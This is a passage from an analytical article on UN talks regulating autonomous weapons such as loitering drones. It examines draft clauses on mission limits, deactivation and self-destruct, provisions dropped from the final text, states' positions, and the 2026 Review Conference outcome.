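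### Limits a drone can carry with it

The December draft lists measures by which states "should" ensure this control. It is hard to tell how much of the list survived. Italy praised the measures that put the concepts into practice, while Panama regretted the loss of operational guidance on applying human judgement and control. The December wording is detailed enough to assess whether a drone that nobody can contact could meet it.

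Under the December draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out autonomously. A Harpy or any other munition can apply these limits without a link. According to Docherty's statement, a later draft also includes them. The December draft sets no maximum search time or area, but the limits must let the people responsible adequately anticipate and control the effects. A separate paragraph prohibits use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL".

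In the earlier example of a half-hour search of a busy road, 12 civilian vehicles were there at the start and 60 more drove in, so the chance of at least one false match was 77 percent. Doing that calculation would help a commander anticipate the danger quite well but would do little to limit it. A critic would have more grounds to object under the United Nations wording than under the American clause on time and area, but the words "as required by IHL" mean the critic would still have to show a breach of existing law.

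Another measure stops the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. If a drone is authorised to search two kilometres of road for ten minutes and its link fails, nobody can approve more time or distance, so the original limits apply for the rest of the flight.

This measure would not necessarily stop a drone from replacing the target its pilot had marked. Before launch, a crew could set the drone to follow the marked truck and, if it loses both the truck and the link, to attack any other truck nearby, so a person would have authorised the change in advance. Türkiye said the corresponding paragraph allows autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and gave self-protection and navigation as examples. An army could extend that reading to cover a second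 truck. The Pentagon's 2012 sentence on lost communications would have barred this design unless senior officials approved it.

It is also uncertain how strict the measure is now. In Docherty's summary from 1 September, only a human could change the target and mission parameters. Two days later, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said he now used "material" throughout the text because words such as "substantially" were too ambiguous. After adoption, France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among the matters that were missing or needed more discussion. So the paragraph that Türkiye can accept may be the same one that France considers unfinished.

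### Deactivation "and/or" self-destruction

The December draft asks states to ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms, such as a device that disarms the warhead. Because of the "or", a drone with no radio receiver would seem to comply if it blows itself up at the end of its search.

With only a self-destruct mechanism, an operator cannot act on new information. Suppose such a drone has 30 minutes to search the busy road in the earlier example, and after 4 minutes a scout reports that the army truck has left and civilian traffic is still arriving. An operator with a working deactivation command could end the search at once, but the self-destruct mechanism would not end it for another 26 minutes. In that time, at two vehicles a minute, 52 more civilian vehicles would enter the area. If each has a 2 percent chance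 of being falsely matched, the chance of at least one false match is about 65 percent. If the drone attacked one of these vehicles, it would do so before the self-destruct mechanism was due to activate.

The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves. This protects people who cross the field months later, but not someone who steps on a mine on the first day. Similarly, a drone that destroys itself after half an hour protects people who arrive after the search or who might have found its unexploded warhead, but not those in the area during the search.

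A drone that obeys a radio command to deactivate meets the wording of the other half of the clause, even if it keeps attacking once a jammer blocks the command. The December draft does not mention lost communications, so it does not specify whether someone must still be able to deactivate the drone when they fail. A drone can therefore satisfy either half of the clause and still be impossible to stop when someone on the ground sees that the attack should no longer continue.

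Offering a choice is defensible on military grounds. If the clause demanded timely deactivation in all conditions, states could not guarantee that a radio-controlled drone would comply under heavy jamming, so they would either reject the clause or pretend to comply. Self-destruction depends only on the drone itself. The ICRC also accepts self-destruction where necessary, but only alongside its own much tighter limits.

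A weapon can also have a built-in abort that needs no operator. Sari writes that Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. This helps the radar crew if they switch it off in time, but it does not protect civilians nearby if the radar stays on.

A stricter clause could require that the pilot be able to deactivate the drone while the link works, and that the drone end its search when the link fails. It could still allow target lock, because the pilot has already chosen the object. Armies could no longer use these drones to search for new targets inside a jammed area, which is what some of them want the drones for. It is not clear whether the "and/or" survived in the adopted report. Docherty summarised the later draft as requiring an ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon, which leaves the same choice open if neutralising includes self-neutralisation.

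### What the final text lost

Human Rights Watch (2026), written just after the session, reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to design and development or to ethical considerations, and it covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier wording covered international law as a whole. It also drops the wording on traceable weapons, which would have helped with the record of an attack.

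The December draft required states to take the prohibitions and measures into account in design and development as well as in use. Dropping design and development from that requirement matters more for a drone without a link than for most weapons. A commander at the front can choose a smaller search area, but cannot add a self-destruct mechanism or program the software to break off an attack near people, because these have to be built in.

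The chair also removed a paragraph under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. It leaves the text weaker against a manufacturer who sells a drone that searches for people, with no way to stop it.

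The December draft was unusually firm on incidents. Under it, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may have violated humanitarian law. In September the chair shortened a paragraph on state responsibilities, probably the same provision, to its essential points so as not to interfere in "internal matters". France afterwards listed the practical side of accountability among the subjects still to be worked out.

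Even the December wording would have left the investigation to the army that launched the drone, and would not have required it to publish anything. Türkiye also stated for the record that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. The text would not help an outside investigator who has a wrecked computer module find out how its software chose a target.

### Where states and campaigners disagree

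Türkiye accepted the elements on the understanding that they create no new obligations, and repeated that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the duties to verify a target and to cancel an attack. It therefore reads every "must" in the report as applying to each state only as far as that state is already bound, and it does not accept that the wording reflects customary law. STM, which makes the Kargu, is a Turkish company, so Türkiye's reading of what the text permits has practical consequences.

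Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law already covers these weapons, so it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. It agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. The United States praised the agreed description of autonomous weapons and the passages on human judgement. It asked for more time, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In November both countries opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

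Existing law applies, and a treaty full of undefined phrases might add little to it. But Sari and the ICRC read the same rules and disagree about when people must verify a target that software will select later. Drone crews can't reasonably be expected to settle a question that careful lawyers still dispute for the Harpy. If each state chose its own form of control, one army could require a marked target while another accepted a map square, and both could claim to follow the same law.

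The ICRC wants the text to include its restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, and a ban on weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person or whose target description represents people. The quoted wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the treaty banning those mines. The ICRC's ban would rule out the attack Kokhanovskyy described near Chasiv Yar, to the extent that the drones were searching for soldiers. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals will get such weapons once armies have them.

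Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, likewise wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By the end of the September session the number was 70, according to Human Rights Watch. That is a majority of the 128 parties, but decisions require consensus.

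### Two more years, and no decision on a treaty

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their Review Conference, held every five years. The previous one, in December 2021, had also failed to open treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel.

In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

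The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Over the next two years, the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak reports that the parties settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both assessments are fair, because the parties now have a mandate to produce an instrument, while earlier mandates covered only possible elements of one. But the new mandate does not require the instrument to be binding, and any party can still block the outcome in 2028.

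States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the United Nations General Assembly calling for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty outside the CCW could be stricter and would not need Russian or American consent. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW, because the CCW brings together states with very different military interests. A separate treaty might at first bind mostly countries that neither make these drones nor face them, but it could still put pressure on buyers and parts suppliers.
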